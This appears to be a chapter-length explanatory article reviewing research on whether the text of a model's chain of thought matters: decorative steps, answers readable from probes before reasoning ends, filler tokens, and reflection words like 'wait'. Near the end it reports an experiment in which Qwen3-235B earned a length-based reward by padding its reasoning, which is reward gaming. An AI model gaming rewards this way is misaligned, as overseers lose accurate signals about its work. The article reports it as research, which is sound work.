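Even if content is what matters, a model may never use much of a long chain of thought. *Thought Anchors* examined this sentence by sentence in the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. It used one correct and one incorrect solution to each of ten hard mathematics problems that the model solved 25% to 75% of the time. The 20 solutions averaged 144 sentences, and the experimenters generated 100 continuations at each sentence.

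Which sentences in the model's reasoning looked important depended on the method used to measure importance. One method interrupted the reasoning after each sentence and forced an answer. By this measure, calculations changed the answer most. Another method let the model continue to the end, and compared continuations that included the sentence with those that had something different in its place. By that measure, the most important sentences were those that stated a plan or expressed doubt about earlier work.

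In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It was likely to answer 20, which wrongly counts a leading zero. The thirteenth sentence of its reasoning introduced a plan to convert the number to decimal first, and the proportion of continuations that reached the correct answer, 19, rose sharply. Forcing the model to answer right after that sentence did not reveal the sentence's importance, because the model had not yet done the conversion.

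So a sentence that only announces a plan can matter a great deal if the model might otherwise have taken a different approach. The choice of problems favored such sentences, since a model that solves a problem about half the time may well be choosing between a good approach and a bad one. Announcing a plan should matter less on routine work, where the model would nearly always make the same one. Twenty solutions from one model are also a small sample, and *Thought Anchors* describes its findings as preliminary. Du and colleagues also measured importance by letting the model continue. They found that in wrong solutions, the steps most likely to affect the outcome were those that stated a final answer, although several other kinds contributed.

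Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, set out to count the steps that do nothing. They call a step decorative if the final answer barely depends on it. Their test makes small random changes to the numbers in a step, cuts off the reasoning there, and measures the probability that the model gives its original answer. It does this once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps changed too:

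necessity = P(original answer | C, s) − P(original answer | C, s′)

sufficiency = P(original answer | C′, s) − P(original answer | C′, s′)

score = ½ (|necessity| + |sufficiency|)

Here, s is the step, C is everything before it, and a prime marks a version with altered numbers. As with spoiling and restoring activations, the sufficiency term detects steps that repeat information available elsewhere, such as a check of an earlier result.

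Zhao and colleagues counted the steps that scored 0.005 or less, meaning that altering the step changed the probability by at most half a percentage point on average. They tested eleven models with 1.5 billion to 1.1 trillion parameters. On competition mathematics, nearly 60% of the steps in Qwen3.6-35B's reasoning scored this low, compared with about 35% in Kimi-K2.6's and nearly 30% in Nemotron3-Super-120B's. Most of these low-scoring steps were intermediate calculations, which look to a reader like the substance of the solution. In one smaller model, only 6.4% of steps scored above 0.3.

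Some of the steps counted in these percentages are probably useful. The test changes numbers, so it suits calculations better than plans. It also forces an immediate answer, and that method missed the importance of the thirteenth sentence in the binary problem. Zhao and colleagues got stronger evidence by removing the low-scoring steps together. Nemotron3-Super-120B kept most of its accuracy without the lowest-scoring half, whereas removing high-scoring steps quickly lowered it.

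But the model had already written the remaining steps with the removed ones in its context, so the removed steps might have helped to produce them. Training is a better test. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned a smaller model, Nemotron3-Nano-30B, on 300 solutions with half the steps removed. On new competition problems, its reasoning shrank from 732 tokens to 488 while accuracy stayed at 88%. (The abstract gives the reduction as 66%, but these counts give a third.) On GSM8K, which was not in the training data, the reasoning also became shorter, and accuracy rose from 76% to 87%. At least for this model, much of the text it used to write was never needed.

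They also found cases in which a model wrote a correct check but didn't use it, and instead gave a wrong answer based on an earlier mistake. They derived a vector from the contrast between high- and low-scoring steps. Adding this vector to the model's internal state at the check made the model use the check in up to 51% of these cases.

All of this work studies reasoning about mathematics, most of it hidden from users, and none of it removes the remarks that an agent makes between tool calls. The results suggest that such a remark is more likely to serve as memory if it gives a diagnosis that appears nowhere else or announces a course of action when several were open. It is less likely to do so if it repeats the hidden reasoning or the next tool call. Unlike a model solving a mathematics problem, an agent keeps receiving new information from outside, so the value of a remark may depend on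 a tool result that the model has not yet seen.

### Answers that are readable before the reasoning ends

A model doesn't need text to reach an answer it has already settled on. Boppana and colleagues used probes to read a model's internal state, and on easy questions the probes could often predict the answer from the start of the hidden reasoning. To measure how far the text lagged behind, they had another language model look for an answer in the text and compared how quickly its accuracy and the probe's rose over the course of the reasoning. A difference near zero means that both improved together. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on the easy questions and 0.012 on the graduate-level ones. For GPT-OSS-120B, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so that model's text lagged noticeably even on hard questions.

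One of the easy questions asked what the term "New World Order" meant. From the first step, the probe predicted DeepSeek-R1's answer with more than 90% confidence. But the model wrote that it needed to recall the term, and it went through all four options three times without any change in the probe's reading. On a question about Python, the probe at first favored an answer that fitted an older version of the language. At step 38 the reasoning turned to how the newer version behaves, and both the text and the probe's prediction changed to a different answer. Smaller models seemed to need the text more. In the smallest version of DeepSeek-R1, with 1.5 billion parameters, the probe's accuracy on the easy questions began near chance and improved sharply only in the second half of the reasoning.

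Stopping early reduces accuracy only slightly. In the detailed results for DeepSeek-R1, ending the reasoning once the probe was confident enough kept 97% of the original accuracy and used 68% fewer tokens on the easy questions and 50% fewer on the hard ones. (The abstract gives a larger reduction for the easy questions and a smaller one for the hard ones.) *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in several families of reasoning models by measuring the probability of each answer after every step. The models typically made a series of passing guesses and then jumped to a stable answer, often in a single step and well before the reasoning ended. The steps after the jump left the answer's probability unchanged, and stopping there shortened the reasoning by up to 55% with negligible loss. This is evidence only that the text after the jump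 is unnecessary, because the earlier steps may have produced the jump.

Answers do not always form early. *Why2Speak* (2026) probed a model that chooses between actions and can also abstain. On its measure, 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Probes a quarter, a half and three quarters of the way through the reasoning scored between 0.64 and 0.68, about the same as a prediction from the input text alone. The score jumped to 0.976 only at the very end. *Why2Speak* also warns that a probe placed after the reasoning may just pick up what the model has written. The jump may therefore partly reflect a decision already stated in the text, but the low scores before it give no sign that the model had decided in advance.

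The amount of reasoning a developer could cut therefore depends on the task. The amount measured on exam questions that mostly need recall is a poor guide to tasks where many steps depend on earlier ones.

### Influence without relevant meaning

The useful content described so far is the kind a reader would recognize, such as a number, a plan or a check, but words can also influence an answer through association. In *Challenging the Explanation Based on Preceding Tokens*, Huang, Zhang and Zhang (2026) gave LLaMA 2-7B the opening of a story in which a student listens to a lecture by Einstein. In their example, the model continues with "he learned the theory of" and then "relativity". They had ChatGPT reword the part before the answer without changing its meaning, for instance to "he studied the principle of", and compared how likely the answer was after each version.

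In 82.4% of cases for LLaMA 2-7B and 52.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the rewording reduced the answer's log-odds by more than one, which cuts the odds to about a third or less. The researchers then replaced Einstein with someone called Lily, so that nothing in the opening pointed to relativity. For LLaMA, the answer's odds were still about nine times higher on average with the original wording than with the reworded version. For the DeepSeek model, the effect persisted in 58.8% of cases.

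Huang and colleagues' experiment gives little support to their suggestion that a model might produce such words on purpose to help itself reach the answer. "Theory of" precedes "relativity" much more often in ordinary English than "principle of" does, so the words are related to the answer even though they don't state it. Huang and colleagues also kept only stories in which the model went on to produce the expected answer, which favors the original wording over any substitute. The reported percentages all correspond to whole numbers out of 17, so there were probably only 17 cases. The texts were ordinary narrative, not hidden reasoning or an agent's commentary.

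The experiment shows that rewording a passage can change what the model writes next, even when the meaning stays the same. This matters most when several next words are about equally likely. Lanham and colleagues' paraphrases barely changed accuracy, perhaps because a calculation constrains its result much more tightly than a story constrains its next noun.

An association can also reduce accuracy. Ballon and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B put formatting code for a boxed answer into 27% of its reasoning traces. The code contained no information about the question but pushed the model toward option A. Accuracy was clearly lower with the complete reasoning than with only the first 90% of it.

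In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers (about 380 million parameters) from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. Each of the 500,000 training examples contained a maze, a record of the steps a standard search algorithm took to solve it, and the path. For comparison, they trained one model without the search records and another with each maze paired with the search record of a different maze.

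On new mazes of the same type, the model trained without search records found a valid path 10.0% of the time, compared with 79.9% for the model trained on correct records and 83.3% for the model trained on mismatched records. The last model did this even though none of the records it wrote was a valid search of the maze it was given. With a second type of maze in training, mismatched records led to 89.1% and correct records to 56.2%. Mixing correct and mismatched records worked worse than using mostly one or the other, which led Valmeekam and colleagues to suggest that consistency matters more than correctness.

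This seems to contradict Ballon and colleagues, whose models gained nothing from reasoning about a different question and sometimes did much worse. The difference is probably in the training. Existing reasoning models learned from text that usually bears on the problem, so they use its content, and mismatched text can lead them to wrong answers. The maze models learned from records that never matched the problem, so relying on the content would not have helped them. Valmeekam and colleagues also fine-tuned an existing model, Qwen3-8B, and got results largely consistent with those of the small models, so further training may be enough to change how a model uses such text. They caution, though, that this test is hard to interpret because the model's earlier training is unknown.

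A mismatched record cannot serve as memory for the search, because it describes another maze. It may have helped during training by teaching the model how mazes work, such as which squares count as neighbors. Or the model may have used the extra positions to work on the path while it wrote an irrelevant record, since the computation at each position could still use the maze in the input. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

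## Extra computation over tokens that carry no information

Filler tokens, such as a row of dots or the numbers from 1 to 300, test more directly than the mazes whether models compute at extra positions. Researchers put the filler between a question and its answer and have the model answer without written reasoning. The filler is the same for every question, so it carries no information about the problem. If it raises accuracy, the gain must come from what the model computes at those positions or from some side effect of a longer input.

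### Wider but not deeper

Suppose the question is "What is the atomic number of tungsten plus the atomic number of carbon?" The model has to recall 74 and 6 and add them to get 80. It may already recall 74 at the "tungsten" position, but attention only looks back, so the computation there can't use the rest of the question. Only the positions at the end have access to all of it, and without filler the model has hardly more than one pass there to collect both numbers, add them and produce the answer. Ten dots after the question add ten positions with access to the whole question. The model can process tungsten at one and carbon at another, and use both results at the answer position.

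The dots add more columns but don't make any column taller. Later columns can still use a result only in the layers above it, so a chain of steps that depend on one another can't be longer than the layers allow, however many dots there are. Writing the result down avoids this limit, as "604" did in the earlier sum. A dot can't carry a result that way, since the next token will be another dot whatever the model has computed. Filler supplied by the developer is faster to process than a chain of thought, because the software can process all the dots together but has to generate a chain of thought one token at a time.

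Two sets of proofs from 2025 make this precise by comparing transformers with Boolean circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates. A circuit's depth is the length of the longest path from input to output, roughly the number of steps that must happen in sequence. London and Kanade (2025), in *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers*, assign one pause token (another name for a filler token) to every gate and every wire of a circuit. Two transformer layers then compute one layer of gates. In the first, the wire tokens copy the values of earlier gates, and in the second, each gate token combines the values on its wires. More pause tokens let the transformer simulate a circuit with more gates, but a deeper circuit needs more transformer layers.

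London and Kanade proved that pause tokens enlarge the set of problems that transformers can solve when they store numbers at a fixed low precision. Without pause tokens, these transformers can compute only some of the functions in AC⁰, the class computed by fixed-depth circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates. With enough pause tokens, they can compute all of them, though the number of tokens needed may grow as some power of the input's length. London and Kanade also proved that for any number of layers, transformers with some larger number of layers can solve problems that those with fewer layers can't solve even with pause tokens. If the precision instead grows slowly with the input's length, transformers with pause tokens match a larger class, TC⁰, whose circuits also have gates that check whether enough of their inputs are on. London and Kanade could not prove that pause tokens are necessary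 in that case, because the known results about the limits of TC⁰ circuits were not strong enough.

*Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) shows that slightly idealized transformers of fixed depth can solve exactly the problems in TC⁰ when they use padding tokens as storage. If the input has n tokens, then nᵏ padding tokens provide one place for every combination of k positions. For example, to check a statement about every pair of words in a 100-word text, a model could use 10,000 padding tokens, evaluate the statement for all the pairs at once, and count in one attention step how many are true. Solving problems outside TC⁰ requires more depth, which a model can gain by running the same block of layers repeatedly. Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, a chain of thought can solve still more problems, but it gives up the parallel processing.

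These theorems establish that suitable weights exist, not that training will find them. London and Kanade also trained a small two-layer transformer to decide whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones. When they trained it on the final answer alone, it never did better than guessing, with or without pause tokens. They then added hints to the training, labeling the pause tokens with whether the string has at least one 1, at least two, and so on. With these hints, the model with pause tokens stayed accurate on much longer strings than the model without them, which had fallen to guessing by a length of 100. (The second model also had hints, but different ones, because its earlier positions couldn't read the whole string.)

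### Models that gain without special training

The early experiments also suggested that models need special training to use filler. Lanham and colleagues (2023) found no benefit from dots. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, taught small transformers to use them, but only with training examples whose reasoning could be split into parallel parts. Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Think Before You Speak*, improved results on several benchmarks, including common-sense questions and grade-school mathematics, by including pause tokens from the first stage of training. Adding the tokens only in a later stage gave mixed results.

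*Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats...* (Greenblatt, December 2025) found that many newer models do better with filler, without any such training. The main test used 907 fairly easy competition problems, mostly from an American contest for middle schools. The model saw ten solved examples and then had to give a number immediately. Claude Opus 4.5 got 45% right without filler and 51% when the prompt included the numbers from 1 to 300 after the problem. It got 50% with repeated dots and 51% with 300 words of lorem ipsum, a mock Latin placeholder text.

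A reader asked whether the gain might come from the prompt's description of the filler as extra space to process the problem. Greenblatt tested this and found that, for this model, the gain came from the filler tokens, not the description. When the prompt described filler but contained none, accuracy was 45.8%, almost the same as without the description. When it contained filler but no explanation, accuracy was 50.4%, and calling the filler numbers "distractor tokens" made no difference either.

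Repeating the question worked as well as filler or better. With the problem stated five times, Opus 4.5 again got 51%. Qwen3-235B, a weaker model, rose from 31.6% to 35.8% with repeats but only to 32.7% with filler, a difference small enough to be chance. Attention plausibly explains why repetition is more reliable. In the first copy of a problem, the column above an early number can't use anything that follows it, but in the second copy every column can use the whole problem. The columns also sit above words that matter to the problem, so the model may need less skill to use them. A repeated question is superfluous to a human reader but still carries information, so its success is weaker evidence that extra positions help by themselves.

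GPT-5.1 did not benefit from extra tokens on either of Greenblatt's two datasets. On the second, a set of generated arithmetic problems with five to seven operations, adding a count to 100 raised Opus 4.5 from 46.8% to 58.7% but lowered Gemini 3 Pro from 53.2% to 31.8%. Repeating the problem ten times raised Gemini 3 Pro to 68.3%, so the model could use extra positions and something about the counting must have disrupted it. Too much filler can also lower accuracy, as when GPT-4.1's arithmetic score fell from 15.8% without filler to 11.0% when the prompt included a count to 1,000.

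These gains are small compared with the gain from written reasoning. When allowed up to 12,000 tokens of reasoning, Opus 4.5 solved 90.6% of the competition problems. Because the problems involve a lot of arithmetic, Greenblatt left open whether filler helps with anything else.

### Seventy-four, six and eighty

The best evidence about what happens at the filler positions comes from open models, because outside researchers can't see inside Claude or Gemini. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) studied two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, on four tasks with known intermediate results. The tungsten question is one of the paper's examples. Each prompt contained five solved examples with the same kind of filler. The table gives accuracy without filler and with one of the amounts that worked better.

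| Task | Example | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a number to one fact | The age at which Mozart died plus 93 | 54% → 72% | – |
| Add two facts | The atomic number of tungsten plus that of carbon | 21.1% → 24.1% | 27.3% → 35.6% |
| Find a letter in a recalled name | The last letter of the capital of Haryana | 61% → 70% | 69% → 75% |
| Solve a system of equations | If ab = 51 and da = 2ab − 21, what is 3da − 79? | 31.1% → 61.0% | 18.4% → 36.4% |

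The largest gains came on the equations (Kimi K2 had an easier version), even though each operation there depends on the one before and filler adds no steps. The chain has only four operations, and these models have about 60 layers. Filler can't help with a chain too long for the layers, but it can make a model more reliable on one that fits, as Greenblatt also notes. Filler before the question gave no gain on any of these tasks, as the account of extra columns predicts, because the computation at a dot can't use a question that comes after it.

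Brauer and colleagues first measured where the answer position directs its attention, using the questions with one fact. With or without filler, 70 to 90% goes to the instructions and solved examples, but filler changes how the rest is distributed. In layer 40 of DeepSeek V3, the answer position gives 15.8% of its attention to the question when there is no filler, but only 3 to 4% when there is. The filler dots receive 13% if there are ten of them and 18% if there are a hundred, and they attend to the question and to earlier dots. Much of the information that went directly from the question to the answer position can therefore pass through the filler instead.

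To find out what the filler positions hold, they used the logit lens, which converts the vector partway up a column into token probabilities as if the column ended there. Looking only at numbers, they measured how often the most probable one was the first atomic number, the second, or the sum. In questions that DeepSeek V3 answered correctly with ten dots, the first number was most often the top candidate at the label "Filler:" that introduces the dots, in 79% of cases. The second peaked at a later dot, in 58% of cases, and the sum at the answer position, two layers from the top, in 88%. For the tungsten question, we would therefore expect to find 74 where the filler begins, 6 partway through the dots, and 80 only at the end.

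By one measure, both atomic numbers were readable in 55% of the model's wrong answers and 34% of its correct ones, while their sum was readable in 2% of the wrong answers and 22% of the correct ones. So when the model answered wrongly, it had typically recalled 74 and 6 but failed to add them. This fits the idea that filler adds width, because the model can recall two facts in parallel but can't add them until it has both.

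On the equations, Brauer and colleagues compared filler with written reasoning. Without filler, the intermediate values appear at the answer position, one after another in successively higher layers. With 25 dots, they appear in the same order up the layers, but spread across the dots. When the model writes its reasoning, each value appears just before the model writes it. The filler computation therefore looks more like the model's usual single pass, spread over more token positions, than like a silent chain of thought. They present this as a visual comparison on one task, not as proof that the two methods differ.

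The logit lens, like a probe, can only show that information is present. To test whether the answer depends on that information, Brauer and colleagues copied keys and values in the KV cache from one run to another. For example, two runs might have 50 dots each, one with the question tungsten plus carbon and the other with gold plus carbon, which is 79 + 6 = 85. The experimenter copies the keys and values at the dots from the gold run (the donor) into the tungsten run and leaves the tungsten question unchanged. Across 405 such pairs, the donor's answer (here 85) typically rose from 88th to 18th in the model's ranking of next tokens.

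Copying only the 12 positions where the first number was readable produced 93% of that rise. Copying the other 41 positions together moved the donor's answer by just 12 places. This is strong evidence that the model uses the number read by the lens.

The transplants seldom made the model give the donor's answer, though. It did so in 7% of these pairs, and in 13% of pairs when the questions had a single fact and the prompt had 100 dots. On the equations, the transplant changed the answer in 35% of pairs but produced the donor's answer in only 6%, so most of the changes only disrupted the calculation. The answer position could still attend to the original question, which probably explains why the transplanted values rarely determined the answer.

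The experimenters supplied all of this filler, but in a real conversation the model writes the superfluous text itself. Brauer and colleagues had Kimi K2.5, a later model trained to reason in writing, produce its own filler before answering systems of equations. They suppressed its usual reasoning and gave it examples to imitate. Accuracy was 28.7% without filler, 39.2% when the model wrote 25 dots and 45.8% when it counted to 25. These figures include only the 927 of 1,300 attempts in which the model kept to the format. In most of the others it skipped the dots and answered at once. If it tended to do so on harder questions, excluding those attempts made the gain look larger than it was. But supplied filler gave Kimi K2.5 a similar gain, from 31% to 46%, without excluding attempts in this way. Producing the dots doesn't seem to use up the extra capacity they provide.

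### The choice of filler

If extra positions were all that mattered, any filler should work. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) tried 17 types, including counting, Fibonacci numbers, random numbers, animal names and the word "pause" repeated. They tested 13 models on arithmetic problems like Greenblatt's and on multiplying four-digit numbers, and some models on counting the variables in a piece of code. Gains reached as much as 13 percentage points. Claude Opus 4.5 improved with almost every type of filler and got worse with none. Counting to 100 raised its arithmetic score from 45.8% to 57.0%, very close to Greenblatt's result, and its multiplication score from 71.8% to 81.8%. It did about as well when it wrote the word "pause" itself as when the experimenters supplied it.

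Other models were less consistent. GPT-5.2 gained three points on arithmetic and lost two on multiplication. Kimi K2.5 gained three points on multiplication but nothing on arithmetic, although filler had helped it a lot with systems of equations. GPT-5.5 scored 99.8% on arithmetic without filler, which left almost no room for a gain.

The most impressive result is Claude Opus 4.6's rise from 61.7% to 91.7% on arithmetic, but Baherwani and colleagues warn that selection inflates it. The model was told to answer immediately, but it wrote out its reasoning in about 90% of the runs with filler. They discarded those runs, and the remaining problems were probably the easy ones. With Opus 4.5, they could prevent this by starting the response with "Answer:" so that the model had to continue with a number. Its accuracy with filler then fell from 67% to between 57% and 58%, so selection alone had added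 about ten points. They couldn't do the same with Opus 4.6 because developers can't start its responses.

With Qwen3-235B, the effect of a filler type depended on what else was in the prompt. On multiplication without solved examples, 13 of the 17 types lowered accuracy at one of the lengths tested. With ten examples, all 17 raised it at that length, and the types that had hurt most tended to help most. No type helped on arithmetic, where the model got only about 11% right without filler. Every type helped on counting variables in code, and animal names helped much more than Fibonacci numbers. Copying the internal vectors of the animal names into a run with Fibonacci numbers recovered over 90% of the difference, as long as the vectors were copied in roughly the first third of the layers. The filler words were unrelated to the code, but different words still produced different vectors in the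 early layers, and some of these apparently suit the model's later computation better.

The worst losses had a simpler cause. Qwen3.5-397B multiplied correctly 90.6% of the time without filler, but almost never after a list of animals, fruits or colors. The list had prompted the model to write very long outputs instead of short answers, and had not destroyed its ability to multiply.

Baherwani and colleagues also tested whether filler positions need to attend to the question. In Qwen3-235B, they blocked attention from the filler to everything before it. On multiplication without examples, accuracy was 57.3% with no filler, 60.9% with ordinary counting and 60.7% with counting that could not attend to the question. The gain also persisted in further runs with somewhat different baselines, including with random numbers as filler after ten examples. Because the blocked filler positions had no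 access to the question, this gain can't come from working on the question at those positions. They suggest that the filler may change how the answer position distributes its attention, or that moving the answer further from the question may matter.

The gains in these masking tests were only a few points, and they came from one model that benefits little from filler. They don't undermine the transplant results in DeepSeek V3, where the dots clearly held numbers specific to the question. But they mean that a rise in accuracy after adding filler isn't enough to show that the model used the filler to compute.

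### A shift in the first layer

Shi, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Meaningless Tokens, Meaningful Gains*, propose an explanation that doesn't depend on extra computation at the filler positions. They placed a long string of slashes between the general instructions and the question, and tested six models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, far smaller than the others in this section. The average gains were small. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B went from 63.9% to 65.9% on the MATH-500 problems, and Llama-3.1-8B from 41.8% to 42.1%. The biggest gain was about five points, for the 32-billion-parameter model on AIME 2024, a competition with only 30 problems.

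Since attention weights must add up to one, every slash takes a little attention away from the words of the question. The slashes also have nearly identical values. The output of attention at each word of the question therefore changes in about the same way:

new output ≈ λ × old output + a small shift

Here λ is slightly less than one. This output goes to the next part of the layer, which processes each position separately and contains many units that are either active or close to zero. Shi and colleagues found that after the change, fewer units in the first layer were close to zero and more had large values. They suggest this helps because digits, operators and conjunctions, which matter in mathematics, normally leave an unusually large share of these units almost inactive.

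To test the explanation, they removed the slashes and pushed some of the near-zero values outward directly. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 72.4% on MATH-500 with neither change, 75.0% with the slashes and 73.4% with the altered values. For Llama-3.1-8B the figures were 43.0%, 44.9% and 45.8%. So a model can get a gain of this size without extra tokens. The evidence that both gains have the same cause is weaker, because two different changes can each improve a score by a point or two. The benefit of the slashes also depended heavily on their number and position. Choosing a good number of slashes for each model makes the gain look larger and more reliable than it is.

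This account can't replace the one based on extra columns. The slashes come before the question, so they can't hold anything about it, and they shift every question in much the same way. A uniform shift would not explain why copying a few dots from a question about gold makes 85 a more likely answer to a question about tungsten. Filler before the question also didn't help the larger models much, if at all. Brauer and colleagues saw no gain from it, and in Baherwani and colleagues' tests it raised Opus 4.5's multiplication score and lowered its arithmetic score, each by less than two points. But a similar shift could explain the gain that remained when Qwen3-235B's filler couldn't attend to the question. Filler probably helps different models for different reasons, and sometimes for more than one reason.

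### From dots to sentences

Adding filler similar to "errr" to every prompt helps some models when they have to answer without reasoning. The claim from the caveman dispute that tokens are units of thinking is therefore partly right. But it may not apply to a model's polite openers and progress notes, because ordinary prose differs from a row of dots in several ways.

In most current products, such prose accompanies hidden reasoning, but all the evidence from Greenblatt, Brauer and colleagues, and Baherwani and colleagues comes from models that had to answer without it. Hidden reasoning can run to thousands of tokens. It supplies the same kind of extra columns and also lets the model write down intermediate results, so a short remark afterward adds little. Extra width is most likely to help an agent that works without hidden reasoning. If such an agent has just received the contents of the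 date parser, the columns above its next remark are the first with access to the whole file, and they come before the tool call that edits it. One reader of Greenblatt's article had noticed that Claude Code is much more likely to write a short message before each tool call when reasoning is off, and wondered whether the messages give the model time to think. This observation is informal, and it would also make sense if the content of the messages were useful, as a visible substitute for the missing reasoning.

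The number of tokens also matters. Greenblatt found that counting to 30, which takes roughly 60 tokens, gave Opus 4.5 about two-thirds of the gain from counting to 300. "Happy to help with this!" takes about six tokens. A full paragraph that restates the task and announces a plan is closer in length to the filler in these experiments. It may also repeat parts of the question, and repeating the question helped more reliably than adding dots. However, the repeats in Greenblatt's test were exact copies in the user's message, and Wang and Reid found that restatements in models' own solutions were no more common in correct solutions than in wrong ones.

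Dots also don't require the model to compose anything. At every position in a sentence, the model has to work out a suitable next word, which may compete with other computation at that position. Opus 4.5 and Kimi K2.5 both benefited from filler they produced themselves, but filler like "pause pause pause" or "11 12 13" is very easy to continue. The lorem ipsum in Greenblatt's test is more like prose, but the model only had to read it. Models also only had to read the fluent padding that Wang and Reid added to solutions, and it made little difference for most of them. The caveman thread's suggestion that easy words free up capacity could be right for "I'd be happy to help", but is less likely to hold for a sentence that explains a bug.

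Baherwani and colleagues came closest to testing whether a model can write about one thing while computing another. They gave Qwen3-235B two grade-school problems in one prompt and trained it with a reward for answering the second correctly while keeping its reasoning about the second short relative to its reasoning about the first. The model could have earned this reward by doing some of the second problem's work while it wrote about the first, but it padded the text about the first problem instead. Deleting that text did not lower accuracy on the second problem, but deleting the reasoning about the second problem did. Because padding was an easier way to earn the reward, the result doesn't show that the model was incapable of working on one problem while writing about another. In separate experiments, they trained the same model on prompts with filler, and neither reinforcement learning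 nor imitation of examples gave it a benefit from filler that lasted in later tests.

London and Kanade give a reason to expect this. The reasoning in training data mostly proceeds one step after another, which filler can't support, so a model trained on it will probably learn to write words that bear on the problem. A direct test for the calendar agent would leave its hidden reasoning on and compare how it does the job with its usual remarks, with the same number of dots in their place, and with neither. If the dots worked as well as the remarks and both beat having neither, the remarks would be helping through the positions they add, not their words.

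## Words that change how the model continues

A word such as "wait" can affect a model's answer, even though it records no result and adds only one position for computation, because some continuations are much more common after it than after other words. The list of animals that led Qwen3.5-397B to write long outputs instead of short answers had the same kind of effect. A word or passage that changes what the model computes afterward, whatever it means to the reader, can be called a thought marker, though this isn't an established term. Researchers mostly study reflection words like "wait", "hmm" and "alternatively" in models that write long chains of thought.

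Suppose the calendar agent has just written in its hidden reasoning, "So February 2028 has 28 days", which is wrong. Its next word is "Wait" with probability 0.3. After "Wait" it goes on to check the claim 90% of the time, and after any other word only 20% of the time. (All these numbers are invented.) The chance of an immediate check is then:

P(check) = 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.41

If the developer's software inserts "Wait" at this point, the chance rises to 0.9, and if the software blocks "Wait", the chance falls to 0.2. But blocking the word may only delay the check, because the wrong claim is still in the text and the agent can notice it later and begin the check with some other word. If each sentence gives the agent a 0.2 chance of checking, it will have checked within five sentences about two times in three (1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67).

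All these probabilities were measured from the same starting text, so the word causes the difference between 0.9 and 0.2. Most studies compare different texts, where the word may not cause what follows it. For example, an odd-looking calculation could make the model more likely both to write "Wait" and to check, and the model might then check just as often without the word.

### Symptom or cause

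Reflection words and checks occur together. *Neural Chain-of-Thought Search* (2026) examined competition mathematics solutions by two small DeepSeek-R1-Distill models. When a step opened with "Wait", other language models classified it as reflection more than 90% of the time, although the word may have influenced their classification.

Errors account for part of this association. In *Inherited, Not Invented*, Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) gave OLMo-3 7B either correct solution steps or the same steps with one arithmetic error, and recorded whether "wait" appeared in the next two sentences. After reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers, the model wrote "wait" in 73.7% of cases with an error and 25.4% of cases without one. Before that training, the figures were 47.1% and 19.9%.

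This may be why "wait" is more common in solutions that turn out wrong. In *Oops, Wait*, Hwang, Heo and colleagues (2026) measured how likely DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B was to begin a new paragraph with "Wait". The probability averaged 25.75% in wrong solutions and 15.40% in correct ones. As with length, harder problems may explain the difference, so these figures don't show that the word does harm.

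In successful solutions, Hwang and colleagues saw a sudden jump toward the answer like the one Scalena and colleagues reported. A "wait" tends to reopen the problem if it comes before the jump and to recheck an answer already reached if it comes after. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) describes a similar pattern in a single solution by a small Qwen model, where two early "Wait"s led to useful corrections and two late ones led to long unproductive stretches.

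Inserting "wait" into a solution is a better test of cause. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?*, Ding, Chen and colleagues (2025) inserted it once into each of 100 solutions by the 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen that had not contained the word. Over the next 20 positions, the probability of another "wait" rose about a hundredfold. That probability may still have been small if it started very low, and the test did not measure whether the model checked anything.

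### Information peaks

Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Reasoning Dynamics with Mutual Information*, used models' internal vectors to look for important words. Mutual information is how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Using 100 competition problems, they estimated the mutual information between a model's internal vector at each step of its writing and the vector for the correct answer. In six reasoning models, most steps scored low, but at most 5% of steps had sharp peaks. At those peaks, the model was usually about to write a word like "So", "Hmm", "Wait" or "Therefore".

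They also proved a limit on the probability of a wrong answer, pₑ, for a model that makes the best possible use of its internal vectors h₁, h₂ and so on:

pₑ ≤ ½ [H(y) − Σⱼ I(y; hⱼ | h₁, …, hⱼ₋₁)]

Here H(y) is the initial uncertainty about the correct answer y, and each term of the sum is the information that one vector adds to the earlier ones. A peak measures the information in one vector alone, so it lowers the limit only if the earlier vectors did not already contain that information. The peak also occurs in the vector that produces "Wait", before the model has read the word as input. This fits the view that the word is a result of the information at least as well as the view that it is a cause.

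Qian and colleagues then set the probability of these words to zero. Accuracy on three sets of mathematics problems fell markedly, while blocking the same number of other, randomly chosen tokens had little effect. But the words they collected at the peaks include "So", "Let", "I", "If" and "Therefore", which are hard to avoid when writing mathematics, and the models may seldom use the random tokens anyway. When the software blocked "Wait", a model sometimes wrote "But wait" instead.

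In another experiment, they let the model choose its own words, but whenever it produced one of the peak words, they ran the internal vector through one layer a second time. This raised the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter distilled model on AIME 2024 by a fifth, which is tentative evidence that the computation at these positions matters.

### Forcing the model to continue

By then, researchers were already using "Wait" to prolong reasoning. For *s1* (January 2025), Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 questions with worked reasoning. When the model was about to end its reasoning, their software appended "Wait" to make it continue. The model often rechecked its answer and fixed mistakes, and its accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 50% to 57%, which is two more problems out of 30.

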